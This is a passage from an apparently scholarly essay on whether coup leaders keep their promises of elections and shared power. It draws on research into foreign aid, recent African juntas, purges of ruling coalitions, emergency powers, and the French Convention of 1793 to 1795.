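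In this model, a coup leader may hold an election regardless of what he promised. He does so because staying in power has become harder or because he expects voters to choose policies he likes. Counting elections therefore can't separate honest leaders from those who had no better option.

The main evidence for the model concerns foreign aid. Between 1991 and 2001, countries that depended heavily on Western aid had a 30 percent chance of holding a competitive election in any given year after a coup, compared with 12 percent for countries that depended on it little. Goemans and Marinov found no such relationship for the period from 1960 to 1990. Aid also fell by an average of 20 percent after coups in the later period, but did not change after coups in the earlier one.

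Coup leaders in Niger were under pressure to hold elections because foreign aid paid for some 80 percent of the government's operating budget. Major Daouda Malam Wanké, who seized power in 1999, assured the European Union that elections would come soon and asked for help. After another coup in 2010, General Salou Djibo also scheduled and held elections, but Goemans (2014) points out in *A coup for democracy?* that he first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

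Goemans and Marinov also found that elections became less likely as time passed after a coup. For the 1990s, they estimated that each further year reduced the odds by about 6 percent. Rulers may entrench themselves, or those who intended to hold elections may have done so early, leaving mostly reluctant rulers in the data. In either case, a junta that has gone several years without an election is less likely to hold one than a new junta is.

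Aid gives donors influence only if a junta cannot replace it. Goemans argues that the collapse of the Soviet Union mattered partly because it removed the main alternative source of money. Other patrons can also provide money. After the Egyptian army overthrew the elected president in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states immediately offered $12 billion, according to Oxford University Press (2016).

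### Coups against dictators

Successful coups against dictatorships lead to democracy much more often than they used to, but a new dictatorship is still the most common result. Between 1990 and 2015, half of these coups produced a new dictatorship, and 40 percent led to democracy within two years. During the Cold War, the figures were 56 and 14 percent. Most of the remaining coups replaced the leader and left the regime as it was.

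These figures are compatible with Goemans and Marinov's because the two sets measure different things. If an army overthrows an elected president, rules for eighteen months and then holds an honest election, Goemans and Marinov count this as a coup that led to an election, but a study of coups against dictators leaves it out. If an officer overthrows a dictator, legalises a few opposition parties and wins an election that he controls, Goemans and Marinov can count that as a competitive election too, even though one dictatorship has replaced another.

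The better measure depends on the question. When officers overthrow a democracy and promise an election, the case belongs in any count of kept promises because they either hold the election or do not. It should not count as evidence that coups are good for democracy, because most of these countries would have held elections anyway. Guinea-Bissau, for example, held an election three days before the army seized power in November 2025. If the junta eventually holds an honest election, it will have kept its promise late, and it will only have restored something it took away.

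A coup against a dictator may lead to an election that would not otherwise have happened. In 1991, Moussa Traoré's one-party government in Mali refused demands for reform and fired on protesters. The army removed him and then gave up power through competitive elections. Without the coup, he might have ruled for many more years, or the protesters might have brought him down themselves. A count of elections after coups does not show what would have happened without them.

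Researchers can partly fill this gap by asking whether dictatorships become democratic more often just after a coup than at other times. Since 1990, transitions to democracy within the same country were more common after recent coups, but comparing different years of the same regime gives a link too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Comparing years within a regime accounts for military regimes being more prone to both coups and democratisation. But it effectively drops the sixteen regimes that were so short-lived that every year of their rule came soon after a coup. Half of these became democracies. Many had begun with the overthrow of a democracy, however, so including them credits armies with restoring democracy after they had overthrown it. On either comparison, a recent coup makes it more likely that one dictatorship will replace another.

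### African coups since 2020

Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou measured how many days the armed forces took to hand power to a civilian after each African coup, a much easier test than an election. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that the median for 2002 to 2020 was 22 days.

A handover of this kind may not mean much, because the civilian could be an ally and the officers could keep their influence or run for office later. Powell accepts this in *The Return of Military Regimes* but adds that up to half of coup cases worldwide between 1990 and 2017 counted as democracies within three years, which means that many armies did more than pretend to give up power.

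According to Powell, no African junta since 2021 has even appointed a civilian figurehead. The junta that took power in Mali in August 2020 was one of the last to do so. Inclusive Peace's *Praetorianism on the march in the Sahel* recounts that the junta dissolved itself after agreeing to a transition under civilians chosen by the military, but that in May 2021 Colonel Assimi Goïta dismissed those civilians and declared himself president of the transition. Measured by days until handover, the 2020 coup still looks like a quick exit.

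allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts eleven successful coups in nine African countries between 2020 and late 2025. One of the nine is Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary force have been at war since 2023. The table covers the other eight, with the date of each latest position.

| Country | Present ruler took power | Promise | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | May 2021, after a coup in August 2020 | Transition of 18 months, announced in 2020 | No election held and no date set; Goïta still in power (November 2026) |
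| Burkina Faso | September 2022 | Civilian government by 1 July 2024 | Transition extended by five years in 2024; no handover (late 2025) |
| Niger | July 2023 | Return to civilian government | Leader given a five-year mandate in 2025; no handover (late 2025) |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Return to civilian government | Coup leader won a presidential election (December 2025) |
| Chad | April 2021 | Return to civilian government | Coup leader won a presidential election with 61 percent (May 2024) |
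| Gabon | August 2023 | Transfer of power to a civilian government | Coup leader won a presidential election with 94.85 percent (April 2025) |
| Madagascar | October 2025 | Elections within 18 to 24 months | Not yet due; the period ends in October 2027 |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Civilian rule after one year | Elections postponed to November 2028 (November 2026) |

Several of these juntas named a date for returning to elected government, so Yekple and Mitkov go too far when they write that coup makers no longer bother to promise such a return. The clearer change is that juntas now seem to have little fear of missing the date. In October, Guinea-Bissau's prime minister warned that the country was not ready for a December election and offered no other date, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Pushes Elections to 2028, Extending Rule By Two Years* (2026).

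Mali has the longest record of missed dates. A presidential election scheduled for February 2024 never took place, according to University of Pretoria commentary on the region's coups. The junta held a referendum on a new constitution in 2023, but Journal du Mali's *Constitution : 3 ans après, le retour aux urnes en question* (2026) describes that constitution as coexisting with an open-ended transition. In August 2026, six years after the first coup, Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026) reported that Mali still had no timetable for returning to elected institutions. On 24 November, Alwihda Info's *Mali : le président réunit l'ensemble du commandement militaire* (2026) still called Goïta president of the transition.

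In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and promised a transition, but Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew him that September, before the deadline. Traoré then pledged civilian government by July 2024. According to Index on Censorship's *Africa’s appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025), he later extended the transition by five years and said that he would be eligible to stand for election at the end of it. Traoré had the power to keep his promise and did not, whereas Damiba was overthrown before he could keep his. A simple count would miss this difference because it would record only one country and one missing election.

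Gabon held its election within twenty months of the coup, faster than most of the others. By then, Index on Censorship reports, General Brice Oligui Nguema had appointed loyalists to two-thirds of parliament and all nine seats on the constitutional court. A new constitution also allowed soldiers to stand. Oligui Nguema had promised to transfer power, but he ran and won, with 94.85 percent of the vote according to The Standard's *Africa coups*.

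In *Will We See the Gabon Model in the Central Sahel?*, written in spring 2025, Thurston asks why other coup leaders had not held elections as those in Chad and Gabon had. An open-ended transition keeps rivals uncertain and avoids the risk that a strong challenger will emerge. It also postpones arguments about term limits and suits a leader who says that exceptional times require exceptional measures. Thurston suggests that the leaders of Chad and Gabon felt safe enough to hold elections because they had been close to the top before they took power. Chad's leader was the late president's son, and Gabon's was the ousted president's cousin.

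Thurston suggests this cautiously, based on two cases, and Guinea now counts somewhat against it. Mamady Doumbouya, a special forces colonel with no such family connection, overthrew the president in 2021, and he also stood for president and won. He may have needed longer to become confident of the result.

Goemans and Marinov's argument about outside pressure may help explain why juntas have become less willing to leave. They ended their main analysis in 2001, partly to keep China's growing presence in poor countries from affecting the results. Since then, coup leaders have gained more alternatives to Western support. According to Inclusive Peace, the juntas of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, ended security cooperation with France and turned to Russia, China and Turkey. *Understanding Africa’s Coups* also faults foreign governments for responding inconsistently, accepting some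 coups and rejecting others. In Goemans and Marinov's model, these changes give coup leaders a better chance of staying in power without an election, so fewer of them need to hold one.

Pressure at home has weakened as well. Of the Africans surveyed by Afrobarometer, a research network, 54 percent said the army could legitimately take over if elected leaders abused their power. Yekple and Mitkov found that most people who support such interventions want the soldiers to return power to elected civilians afterwards. Those people could in principle punish a junta for staying, and Yekple and Mitkov cite work by Dahl and Gleditsch that links mass protest to democratic outcomes after coups. But Mali's rulers have banned opposition protests, and Burkina Faso's have abducted opponents and forced critics into the army. Inclusive Peace adds that military rule remains popular in the Sahel despite worsening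 security, so some citizens may not want the promise kept on time.

The reversal also shows that the record of one period can be a poor predictor of the next. Based on the 1991–2004 figures, Mali would have had about a three in four chance of holding a competitive election within five years of a coup. By May 2026, five years after Goïta's second takeover, it had not held one.

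## Data on purges inside the winning coalition

Lists of purges and of junta members offer some evidence of how often the people who promised an election lose power before it is due, as Damiba did in Burkina Faso. Counts of elections cannot measure this. A purge is the removal of members of the ruling group by dismissal, exile, prison or death.

### When leaders purge

Sudduth used news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 to test the prediction that new rulers purge because they are temporarily safe. Sudduth counted a purge when a leader dismissed, demoted or replaced people with access to armed force because they were popular rivals, critics of his policy or suspected plotters, but not when he punished officers who had fought against his coup. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one year in ten.

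The odds of a purge in a dictator's first year were about three times as high for those who took power by coup as for other new dictators. For example, if a dictator who inherited office had a 4 percent chance of purging that year, a coup leader would have a chance of about 11 percent. The ratio fell to about one and a half by the fifth year, and after the sixth there was no clear difference. Dictators who came to power by other means were least likely to purge just after taking office, so being new to office does not by itself explain the early purges by coup leaders.

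Some of these purges might have targeted holdovers from the old government, so Sudduth repeated the analysis without officers who lost their posts because of ties to the previous leader. This removed only 17 of the 320 leader-years, and coup leaders still had about 2.4 times the odds of purging in their first year. Some of the remaining purges may still not have targeted the leader's own supporters, since an officer with no ties to the old government may also have had no part in the coup.

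Coup leaders seem to be safer at first than other new dictators. In their first year, their odds of being toppled by another coup were about a third as high, and the advantage lasted about three years. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, contrast this with Londregan and Poole's older finding that a successful coup raises a country's risk of another for up to six years. Both findings could be true, because a country with a recent coup may be at greater risk than one without, even if its new ruler is safer than a dictator who has just inherited office.

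Sudduth also estimated each leader's yearly risk of losing power in a coup and compared it with the usual level in his country. When the risk was one percentage point lower, the odds of a purge were roughly 8 to 11 percent higher, and leaders tended to purge more senior officers. If fear were the main motive, we would expect the opposite. But the risk estimates depend partly on whether the leader took power by coup and how long ago, so this test is not fully independent of the first.

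### Which members they remove

Goldring and Matthews asked which members of the ruling group are most at risk of being purged. They followed 289 people in 32 juntas, party committees and other ruling bodies that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000, for as long as the first leader stayed in office. They counted someone as purged only if the leader expelled them from the ruling body and stripped them of every other powerful post.

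They expected a new ruler to prefer dismissing civilians, because officers and security chiefs help him deal with protests and foreign threats. They also expected him to gain more from removing people who played a leading part in the coup, because those people have shown that they are willing to overthrow a government and have the strongest claim to a share of power.

| Member of the ruling body | Number | Purged | Share |
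|---|---|---|---|
| Officer or security chief, key plotter | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Other officer or security chief | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilian, key plotter | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Other civilian | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |
| All | 289 | 31 | 10.7% |

As predicted, leaders purged a larger share of civilians (14 percent) than of officers (9 percent). Among officers, however, they purged key plotters almost five times as often as others. After adjusting for other differences, such as time in office, Goldring and Matthews estimate that key plotters had a 6.4 percent chance of being purged in a given year, compared with 0.5 percent for other officers.

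Their prediction that civilian key plotters would be most at risk failed, since leaders purged only one of the nine. Five of the other eight were Czechoslovak communists who had taken power in 1948 in a largely civilian coup. Another was Babrak Karmal of Afghanistan. The leadership sent him to Prague as ambassador, but he did not count as purged because he kept a seat on the party's Central Committee. His colleague Hafizullah Amin later had the Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, assassinated. The result is weak evidence about civilian plotters in general because it covers only nine people, five of them from one party.

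The table probably understates how many founders lost their influence. It leaves out demotions like Karmal's, and four of the 32 ruling bodies lasted less than a month, which left little time for a purge.

In Iraq, three officers led the 1968 coup and took the presidency and the interior and defence ministries. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, the president, dismissed the defence minister, Hardan al-Tikriti, in 1970 after Saddam Hussein convinced him that al-Tikriti was plotting. Al-Bakr later forced out the interior minister too. In 1979 Saddam, who had played only a supporting role in the coup, forced out al-Bakr. Anyone who had relied on assurances from the three main plotters then had to deal with Saddam, who may never have given the same assurances.

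An earlier study, *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021), covered 572 members of sixteen ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, including some bodies that had not come to power by coup. It followed most of them for their whole existence and compared founders, who were members on the regime's first day, with later arrivals. Dictators purged 32 percent of founders and 11 percent of the others. Founders negotiate their posts while the leader still needs them, fill their ministries with their own followers and know one another well. Later arrivals usually owe their positions to the leader.

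Half of the 46 purged founders went to prison, nine went into exile, twelve suffered no further punishment, and only two were executed. Of the 45 later arrivals who were purged, 20 were executed. Goldring and Matthews argue that a leader who frees a powerful rival gives him a chance to organise, while killing him may persuade his friends to strike first. Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the leadership but left him free, and Alves then attempted a coup. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew overthrew him in 1979, apparently fearing that he would be next.

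Founders were clearly more likely to be imprisoned than executed, but the evidence that they were more likely to be imprisoned than exiled or simply dismissed is weaker. The sixteen regimes were not a random sample, and the Soviet Union supplied 160 of the 572 people. Goldring and Matthews still found that founders were at greater risk when they left out each regime in turn.

Unlike Sudduth, they found little sign that leaders purge founders mainly in the early years, possibly because their sample included long-lived party regimes as well as juntas. If they are right, founders who survive the first few years are still in danger and cannot assume that the original bargain is secure.

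### Libya's Revolutionary Command Council

In Libya, a group shared power for several years and then quickly lost the ability to do so. In September 1969, young officers led by Muammar Gaddafi overthrew the monarchy and set up a twelve-member Revolutionary Command Council. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin report in *The Rush To Personalize* that the council's membership hardly changed until the mid-1970s. Gaddafi handed the post of prime minister to another member, Major Jallud, in 1972, and in 1974 gave up his remaining administrative duties to concentrate on revolutionary theory. He remained commander in chief, though an observer could reasonably have concluded that the officers were ruling together and that his influence was fading.

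In 1975 Gaddafi's opponents on the council joined other officers in a failed coup attempt. A purge then cut the council from twelve members to five. Gaddafi sidelined the council and the official party, the two bodies that could have restrained him, and created a more compliant congress. He abolished the council in 1977. The army stopped recruiting on professional merit, and members of Gaddafi's tribe, and later his family, took sensitive posts.

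Muammar Gaddafi tightened his control of Libya again after later attempts to overthrow him. In 1980 he needed help from East German advisers to put down a revolt by an air force unit at Tobruk. He then armed revolutionary committees and created several paramilitary forces to offset the regular army, including a brigade led by one of his sons. After another failed coup in 1993, he relied on a single guard force for protection. He ruled largely unchecked until 2011.

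Sudduth's account of timing does not fit Libya well, because the main purge came almost six years after the takeover. The idea that leaders purge when their rivals are weak fits better, since the failed coup had just exposed Gaddafi's opponents and shown that they could not remove him. The coup also shows a weakness in Myerson's argument that the power to depose a leader makes his promises credible, because council members who try to depose him and fail may lose that power for good. It is hard to say which side in Libya broke the bargain first, since some of the members who lost their places had tried to overthrow Gaddafi.

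### How typical Libya is

Timoneda and colleagues tracked leaders before and after 139 failed coups, using data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. They scored personalist rule from 0 to 1 using eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, including whether the leader personally controls them and promotes officers for loyalty. The other four concern the ruling party, including whether the leader chooses its executive committee.

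On average, the estimated score rose from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years of a failed coup, an increase of about 36 percent. Libya's score rose by 62 percent in 1975, a larger increase than the average. Over leaders' whole time in office, the estimated effect was smaller and barely distinguishable from zero.

A failed coup gives a leader a reason to take more power and makes it easier for him to do so. It shows him who his enemies are, and coalition members who stayed out of the plot may accept his new powers because they fear what a rival faction would do to them. Timoneda and colleagues found no strong increase in leaders' power after assassination attempts or the outbreak of civil war, which suggests that not every shock has this effect.

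Purges are one of the eight indicators, so the arrest of the plotters might explain part of the increase, but control of the security forces still rose when Timoneda and colleagues left purges out. They also compared leaders who survived coups with a group whose scores had followed a similar path beforehand. A year later, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher than the comparison group's. This supports the view that surviving a coup caused the increase, though such a comparison cannot rule out every other difference between the groups. Earlier work by Thyne and Powell suggested that failed coups can push leaders towards democratic reform. Some leaders may respond that way, but this evidence suggests that reform is not the usual response.

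In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène sidelined his colleagues before they attempted a coup. He had taken power in 1965 at the head of a 26-member Council of the Revolution. As Colonel Tahar Zbiri's faction gained influence in the council, Boumédiène stopped convening it and made decisions in his cabinet, where he had a majority. On 10 December 1967 he dismissed or reassigned five council members. Zbiri's coup attempt four days later failed. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the army. By 1970 the council had 14 members.

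Benin's military government, which took power in 1972, also purged its own members. Captain Janvier Assogba, a minister, led a failed coup in January 1975 and went to prison. In June the ruler, Mathieu Kérékou, removed Michel Aikpe, the powerful interior minister, who was shot on the pretext of an affair with Kérékou's wife. Aikpe had not led the coup attempt, but Kérékou feared his faction. By the end of the year the country had a new constitution and a single legal party, which Kérékou headed.

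### What a purge does to a promise

A leader breaks a promise to share power when he expels the person he made it to. After Chile's 1973 coup, the heads of the armed forces agreed to make decisions unanimously and rotate the chairmanship of the junta. Augusto Pinochet, the army chief and first chairman, pressed the others to give up rotation and accept majority rule. The air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, tried to limit Pinochet's growing power, and Pinochet eventually expelled him from the junta and the air force. Pinochet had already broken the agreement by then, but expelling Leigh removed the colleague most willing to resist him.

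Purges can also undermine promises to the public, though less directly. Suppose a five-member junta has promised elections, and two members who command troops want the vote to go ahead. The leader takes a risk if he cancels it, but if he first replaces both members with officers who owe him their careers, nobody on the junta is likely to stop him. Key plotters often have enough followers to insist on a bargain, and among officers they are also the ones leaders purge most.

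Policy promises depend less on the founders staying in power. A ruler who wants to redistribute land can do so after jailing half his junta if he still has competent officials.

Most founders, however, escaped a full purge. Even among officers who were key plotters, five in six did so under the first leader. In the study of sixteen regimes, about two-thirds of founders did. A leader may not need to remove most of them, because the fate of one can frighten the rest. But many broken promises must have another explanation, such as founders staying in office and changing their minds.

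A purge can also help a leader keep a promise. If three members of the invented junta wanted to cancel the election, dismissing them might save it. None of these datasets records what the coalition had promised or which side a purged member took, so a count of purges cannot distinguish those that helped keep a promise from those that helped break one.

### Purges in defence of a programme

Revolutionaries often defend purges as a way to protect their programme from opportunists and enemies. Egypt offers some support for this. The Free Officers, who overthrew King Faruq in July 1952, first appointed a civilian prime minister, a wealthy landowner who clashed with them over land reform. After he left, less than two months later, the officers limited how much land anyone could own and redistributed the excess to landless farmers. If he had stayed, they might have had to weaken or abandon the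 reform.

*Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State* (Ketchley and Wenig, 2023) tracks 674 senior officials who had served under the king. The new rulers purged 51 percent of them within a year and another 28 percent the year after. They were more likely to remove very senior officials and those with royal honours, while experienced officials and university graduates tended to last longer. Three years after the coup, a typical senior official with three royal honours, four posts, little experience and no degree had a 4 percent chance of still being in office. A junior graduate with ten years' experience, one post and no royal honours had a 40 percent chance.

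The officers said they were removing corrupt people. But Mohamed Naguib, their first leader, later wrote that some officials' only offence was to have held office under Faruq. The officers tended to remove the most threatening officials even if they were competent. This pattern suggests that they weighed loyalty against the skills they needed to carry out their programme, and usually put loyalty first.

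The officers protected one promise but did not keep the others. They had also pledged to return to barracks after reforming the country, but within six months they had closed the elected parliament and banned all political parties. The purges also went beyond the king's officials when Gamal Abdel Nasser pushed Naguib himself aside in 1954.

Removing officials of the old government is also different from removing fellow founders. In both studies, Goldring and Matthews found that leaders purged founders more than latecomers. If leaders mainly wanted to protect their programme from opportunists, we would expect the opposite, because people who joined a dangerous plot before it succeeded took a much greater risk than those who accepted a post afterwards. Founders may still disagree sincerely about policy, so the finding does not rule out ideological purges, but it fits a struggle for power better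 than a search for opportunists.

A purge over policy can also help a leader change the programme. In 1988 Algeria's president, Chadli Benjedid, dismissed senior officers who were leading opponents of economic liberalisation. A purge can therefore protect founding commitments or help a leader escape them, depending on who was defending those commitments at the time.

### Working with secretive regimes

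Researchers learn about most purges from newspapers and later histories, but some governments reveal too little for these sources to be enough. Sudduth left North Korea, Afghanistan, East Germany and several other countries out of the original dataset for lack of information. If the most secretive governments also purge most often, the dataset will understate the overall purge rate. However, dictators often publicise purges to frighten others, and foreign governments watch for changes in military command. Quiet retirements are probably easier to miss than arrests.

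Dismissals are easier to establish than the motives behind them, because a leader can call any rival incompetent or corrupt, and sometimes the charge will be true. Sudduth's first dataset tried to exclude dismissals without a political motive. A later one, described in *Purging Militaries* (2021), includes them and records the apparent reasons, so that other researchers can decide which to count. It lists 1,007 purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. Under this broader definition, the chance that an authoritarian country had at least one military purge in a given year was about 25 percent in most regions and 18 percent in Latin America. Under Sudduth's narrower definition, purges occurred in only 10 percent of leader-years. The apparent frequency of purges therefore depends heavily on the definition, although the units of the two figures differ slightly.

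The later dataset also shows that leaders who have purged once are more likely than others to purge again, and that most never carry out a violent purge. A study that counted only executions would therefore miss many of the changes that leave no one to restrain a leader. The dataset still omits most civilian members of the ruling group, such as party officials who might insist on a promised constitution.

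Researchers could test the link between purges and broken promises more directly by starting with the coups on Bermeo's list whose leaders promised elections. For each coup, they would identify everyone in the founding coalition and record who was still in office when the elections were due. They would also need to know what each person wanted, because a junta that kept all its members may have agreed unanimously to break its promise.

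## Emergency powers and the removal of limits on office

A ruling group can break its promises without purging anyone, often legally. Juntas that miss an election date usually say that conditions are not yet right, and presidents who outstay a term limit usually change the limit first. Emergency powers are legal authority to suspend ordinary rules, which a government justifies by citing a crisis and presents as temporary. Entrenchment means changing rules or institutions to make the current rulers hard to remove. Rulers often use emergency powers to entrench themselves, making changes that outlast the emergency.

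### Who can end an emergency

Nine out of ten national constitutions contain rules for emergencies. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) compare these rules by who can declare an emergency and on what grounds, who can end it, who exercises the extra powers, what those powers include and who checks their use. Whether a temporary measure stays temporary depends largely on who can end it and whether it expires if nobody acts.

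Suppose the invented general bans public meetings because of a rebellion in the north. If the ban lasts until he announces that the danger has passed, he can extend it by saying nothing. If it lapses after sixty days unless an assembly renews it, he needs a majority every two months. The Roman Republic used automatic expiry, with a six-month limit. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority for each extension. In a parliament of 100 members, the government might need 51 votes the first time, then 60, 70 and 80. At the fourth vote, 21 members could end the emergency against the wishes of the other 79.

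A ruler who decides when his own emergency powers end has several reasons to prolong them, even if he was sincere when he declared the emergency. If he lifts a ban on meetings and rebels then attack, people will blame him, but if he keeps the ban a year too long, it mainly hurts those who wanted to meet. He learns about the danger from security services whose budgets depend on it. Using his powers also makes him enemies among the relatives and followers of the people he jails, so ending the emergency becomes riskier for him the longer it lasts.

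More constitutions now let the head of state declare an emergency, but more also limit that power. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, among constitutions with emergency rules, the share letting the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017. The share requiring someone else's approval rose from 44 to 56 percent over the same period. Fixed time limits that only the legislature can extend also became more common, rising from just under 19 percent of constitutions in 1979 to 36 percent in 2017.

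Bjørnskov and Voigt also score each constitution from 0 (the tightest limits on emergency power) to 1 (no effective limits). Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so the difference between them must lie mostly in whether anyone can make the government obey the rules.

### Emergencies under established governments

Most of the statistical evidence concerns governments that were already in office when they declared an emergency. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree*, used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if four in a hundred democracies without an emergency began to erode in a given year, seven in a hundred with one would.

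Lührmann and Rooney had earlier put the increase at 59 percent in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They took 54 episodes of decline from V-Dem, a project that draws on assessments by more than 3,000 country experts, and matched them with two sources on states of emergency. They adjusted for economic development, inequality and other influences. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases. They did not say in the article how often other declines ended in collapse, so this figure cannot show that emergencies make declines more likely to end that way.

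The link between states of emergency and democratic decline may not be wholly causal, either. A leader who already wants to dismantle democracy will find an emergency useful, and a severe crisis can damage democracy whether or not the government declares an emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its harm by speeding up the growth of the state and weakening democratic politics, rather than through emergency powers.

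The effects of an emergency can outlast it, as they did in Turkey. After soldiers failed to overthrow him in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Lührmann and Rooney, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. During the emergency, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that greatly strengthened the presidency. Those changes stayed in force after the government let the emergency expire in July 2018.

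Governments usually follow their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declarations (about 13 percent) as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. They were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Perhaps governments that expect to lose a vote are tempted to skip it, in which case an additional check can lead to more violations without restraining governments any further.

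During the pandemic, by contrast, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and better rule of law was associated with a higher risk, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026). *The Bound Executive* (2021) uses the experience of 2020 to challenge the common view that ordinary checks on the executive disappear in a crisis. These findings are compatible because a court or parliament can restrain a government after it oversteps its powers.

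### Emergencies after a seizure of power

An elected government that declares an emergency usually leaves the rest of the constitution in force, and its parliament and courts expect to resume their normal work. A junta often suspends the whole constitution, including any clause on how emergencies end, and closes the parliament that would have voted on an extension. Lührmann and Rooney's figures therefore can't be applied directly to coups. The risk may well be higher after a coup because fewer people are in a position to object, but Lührmann and Rooney did not measure it.

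The evidence on new rulers mostly concerns the constitutions they write. In *Coups and Constitutional Change*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) estimate a 42 percent chance of a new constitution after a successful coup. Military coup makers tended to have elected assemblies draft the new constitution, but most of the resulting constitutions resembled those of other autocracies. Guinea's 2010 constitution, which a transitional military government brought into force, scored 0.66 on Bjørnskov and Voigt's index of emergency powers, more than twice the average.

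Existing guarantees do not seem to help much. Bjørnskov, Freytag and Gutmann (2022), in *Coups and the Dynamics of Media Freedom*, found that media freedom was more likely to fall after successful coups than failed ones, and after coups against democracies than against autocracies. Constitutional protection for the media made no difference. Myerson's and Weingast's models would lead us to expect this when nobody can enforce the constitution.

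A new ruler can exploit a genuine disaster. Rafael Trujillo, an army chief, became president of the Dominican Republic in August 1930 after helping to bring down his predecessor. Within weeks, a hurricane wrecked the capital. Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and used the crisis to strengthen his hold on the country, which he dominated until his assassination in 1961.

### France, 1793–1795

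The French revolutionaries also faced a real emergency. They had overthrown the monarchy in August 1792, and voters had elected a National Convention to write a republican constitution. By the spring of 1793 France was at war with Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain and the Dutch Republic, and a revolt had begun in the Vendée, in the west.

On 6 April the Convention set up a Committee of Public Safety to supervise the government. The decree, reproduced in Alpha History's *The Committee of Public Safety is formed (1793)*, required the committee to keep a register of its decisions and report to the Convention every week. The committee's authority would lapse after one month unless the Convention voted to continue it.

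On 2 June armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and forced it to order the arrest of leading Girondins, the more moderate republicans, which left their radical rivals, the Montagnards, in control. Later that month the Convention adopted a constitution that gave the vote to nearly all adult men and provided for a new legislature every year. Voters approved it by about 1.8 million to fewer than 20,000. In adopting it, the Convention also promised to give up power, because a new legislature would replace it once the constitution came into force.

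The Convention celebrated the result on 10 August. The next day a deputy proposed preparing for elections, and Maximilien Robespierre, who had recently joined the committee, objected that elections would replace the Convention with agents of France's enemies. On 10 October the Convention declared that the government would remain "revolutionary until the peace", which suspended the constitution. The decree also placed ministers and generals under the committee's supervision. Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)* shows that some lesser measures were also to last until peace, such as requiring the wealthy residents of rebellious cities to support garrisons there.

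Having the powers expire at peace was a much weaker limit than having them expire after a month, because peace had no fixed date and the government, which gained from delay, would help decide when to negotiate.

The committee's monthly mandate did not restrain it for long either. The Convention renewed it every month until the summer of 1794, while the committee accumulated power. Thiers's *Histoire de la Révolution française* describes the committee's efforts to concentrate all powers in its own hands, the replacement of the ministries by commissions, and the abolition of popular societies other than the Jacobins, the club to which Robespierre belonged. Automatic expiry protects people only if those who vote on renewal feel free to refuse. Deputies who opposed the committee had reason to fear execution, because the revolutionary authorities had executed 21 Girondins in October 1793 and Georges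 Danton, who had called for less severity, in April 1794.

The law of 22 Prairial (10 June 1794) spread that fear more widely. It denied defence counsel to defendants before the Revolutionary Tribunal, let jurors convict without hearing witnesses and left death as the only penalty. It also appeared to let the committees send deputies for trial without the Convention's consent. Over the next seven weeks the authorities guillotined almost 1,400 people in Paris, more than in the preceding fourteen months. Part of the increase came from an earlier decision to try political suspects from the provinces in Paris.

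On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that some of its members were conspiring and refused to name them. Many deputies had tolerated attacks on colleagues as long as they felt safe themselves, but now a large number had reason to act together. The following day, 9 Thermidor, they shouted him down and ordered his arrest. Some of his opponents sat with him on the Committee of Public Safety. He was guillotined on 28 July.

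The deputies soon took back much of the power they had given away. They repealed the law of 22 Prairial within a week and required a quarter of the committee's members to step down each month. In August they confined it mainly to war and foreign affairs. But the committee kept a role in domestic politics. In September Robert Lindet reported on conditions inside France on behalf of three committees, in the *Rapport de Lindet, au nom des comités de Salut public*. A fortnight later the Convention asked the same three committees how to "regenerate" the Jacobins, as the *Archives parlementaires* record. The Convention closed the club in November and abolished the Revolutionary Tribunal in May 1795.

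Voters approved the constitution of 1793, but the Convention never put it into force. When crowds demanded bread and that constitution in the spring of 1795, troops suppressed them. The Convention then wrote a new constitution that gave ordinary voters less influence and made them choose electors who met a property requirement. It also reserved two-thirds of the seats in the next legislature for its own members. Many members had voted to execute the king and feared what a freely elected royalist majority might do to them. In 1796 the new legislature made it a capital crime to call for the constitution of 1793.

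The new constitution also contained emergency provisions, making France the first modern nation state to have them, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt. Removing Robespierre had ended the most violent of the emergency powers, but the promise of 1793 was still not kept, because the people who removed him also stood to lose from keeping it.

### How presidents outlast term limits

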